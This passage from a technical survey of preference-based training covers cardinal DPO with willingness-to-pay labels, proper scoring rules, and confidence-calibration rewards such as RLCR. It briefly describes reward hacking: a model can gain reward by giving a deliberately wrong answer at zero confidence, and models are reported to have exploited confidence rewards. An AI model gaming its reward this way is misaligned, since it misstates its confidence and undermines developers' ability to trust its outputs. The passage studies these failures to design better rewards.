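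They also report that the values people assign to improvements follow a more peaked distribution than the logistic, and treat this as evidence against Bradley-Terry. The evidence is weak, because Bradley-Terry restricts how choices vary when people compare the same two responses, not how values vary across thousands of different pairs.

A few numerical judgements can remove most of the worst-case loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that a number of such judgements proportional to (log m)² keeps the loss factor below a constant, however large m is. They also suggest telling annotators to declare a tie unless one response is much better, which helps when responses either succeed or fail with little in between.

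### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum collected numerical, or cardinal, feedback by asking annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Their dataset covers more than 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's collection. Annotators reported that giving an amount took 6% to 10% longer than giving an ordinary label.

Their method, cardinal DPO, minimises the average of

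(s(y') - s(y) - a)²

where a is the amount for moving from response y to y'. The loss has the same form as Fisch and colleagues' reward distillation, with the annotator's amount in place of a reward model's score difference. For one pair, it multiplies the reference odds of y' over y by exp(a/β). An improvement of one unit therefore changes the odds by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. The developer still decides how value translates into probability, and since each amount concerns a difference between two responses, the group masses stay as free as they were under DPO.

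Whitfill and Slocum ran three experiments:

- **Small models that people could judge directly.** Each choice was between two models that differed on three prompts. Cardinal DPO favoured the model that the annotator preferred overall in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO.
- **Simulated labels.** A reward model supplied the preferences for training Mistral-7B. Cardinal DPO received the exact reward difference and DPO only its sign. Cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO after more than 14,000.
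- **Human labels.** On held-out pairs, cardinal DPO chose the preferred response 51.6% of the time and DPO 51.1%. When larger amounts counted for more, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On pairs that differed in style, DPO did better, with 66.7% against 55.6%.

The first experiment is the most convincing, because people judged the outcome the theory is about. The simulation shows that exact magnitudes are useful, but the magnitudes people give are much noisier. With human labels, both methods were close to chance on unweighted pairs, and their win rates against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark were 5.9% and 3.8%.

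Whitfill and Slocum also found that cardinal DPO predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than DPO. Part of that gap could come from the units, since DPO learns log-odds and has no information about the scale of the amounts.

Annotators did not have to pay the amounts they stated. To make these amounts comparable across annotators, Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. This removes differences in wealth and in how people use the scale, but also any real difference in how much people care overall. For example, a student who urgently needs advice about a grant would count for no more than someone with mild opinions about everything.

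### Training probabilities on outcomes

Strength of preference does not determine how likely an answer is to be true, but the developer can train the model for this directly on outcomes. Supervised training on the correct answers, as in the Qwen3-4B comparison, reaches its optimum when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is right.

The logarithmic loss used in supervised training is a proper scoring rule, which *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) defines as a rule whose expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The Brier score, (q - a)², is another, where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true probability is p, its expected value is

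p(1 - q)² + (1 - p)q² = (q - p)² + p(1 - p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, so the minimum is at q = p.

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one does not have this property. If the first of two answers is right 70% of the time and the second 30%, a model that chooses the first with probability q earns 0.3 + 0.4q on average, so its best policy is to choose that answer every time. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a small change that fixes this for questions with listed options. The model samples option i with probability p_i and receives the reward c_i - p_i, where c_i is 1 if the option is correct and 0 otherwise. If one treats the reward as a constant when differentiating, the expected gradient is

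sum over i of p_i (c_i - p_i) ∇log p_i = sum over i of (c_i - p_i) ∇p_i = -½ ∇ [sum over i of (p_i - c_i)²]

Training therefore follows half the gradient of the Brier score. *Narrow Decision Models* argues that when the correct option is known, it is better to compute the score directly, because this has the same optimum without sampling noise.

*SanSi* (2026) compared this kind of reward with a supervised loss in a decision model that processes each question in repeated passes. These are the results after eight passes, for three random seeds:

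| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward minus stated probability | 71.6%, 71.7%, 71.7% | 0.093, 0.071, 0.064 |
| Supervised loss | 71.3%, 72.6%, 72.0% | 0.099, 0.100, 0.079 |

Calibration error was lower with the reward for all three seeds, while accuracy was slightly lower for two. Three seeds are too few to establish a general advantage, but the experiment shows that reinforcement learning need not cause severe overconfidence when the reward follows a proper scoring rule.

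For open questions, a model can write its confidence next to its answer. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the method in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gives a correct answer with stated confidence q a reward of 1 - (1 - q)², and a wrong answer a reward of -q². If the answer is right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49 (0.91 when the answer is right and -0.49 when it is wrong), while stating 0.99 gives only 0.41.

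When the model's stated confidence equals its probability p of being right, its expected RLCR reward is p², so it also benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the Brier score is safer here than the logarithmic loss. With the logarithmic loss, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets a reward of 0, which is more than the average of 0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19 for an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success.

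RLCR calibrates the confidence number the model writes but doesn't calibrate its output distribution. Since p² is largest for the most likely answer, the model still earns the most reward on average by always giving that answer, even while it writes "70%". A developer who wants 70% of samples to contain one answer and 30% another needs a loss on the answer probabilities. Stated confidence can also be unreliable. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies rewards in which the bonus for a correct answer varies with confidence, and reports that models exploited the confidence reward on practical datasets.

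### Gaps, remedies and costs

| Gap | Remedy | Cost | Remaining assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total probability of separate groups | Comparisons between groups | New labels on chosen pairs | Bradley-Terry describes the labels |
| Total probability of unseen responses | PRO | Weaker preferences and extra settings | The reference is right about unseen responses |
| Same | C2-DPO | A penalty weight to choose | The pair's total or product should stay the same |
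| Same | Supervised term | Less probability for good unseen responses | Preferred responses are worth imitating |
| Direction in which both responses should move | APO-zero or APO-down | Comparing the data with the model's own output | One direction suits the whole dataset |
| Infinite margins | A bounded margin | Win rates no longer map directly to odds | The developer has chosen a sensible bound |
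| A judge with a different rule | Judge-aware likelihood | Knowing the exact rule | The judge follows it consistently |
| Cause of disagreement | Repeated labels and abstentions | Several labels per pair | Repeated answers are independent |
| Strength of preference | Willingness to pay | 6% to 10% more time per label | Amounts are comparable between people |
| Probability that an answer is true | A proper scoring rule on answer probabilities | An answer key | New questions resemble the training questions |
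| Accuracy of stated confidence | RLCR | Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | The developer needs a calibrated number, not varied answers |
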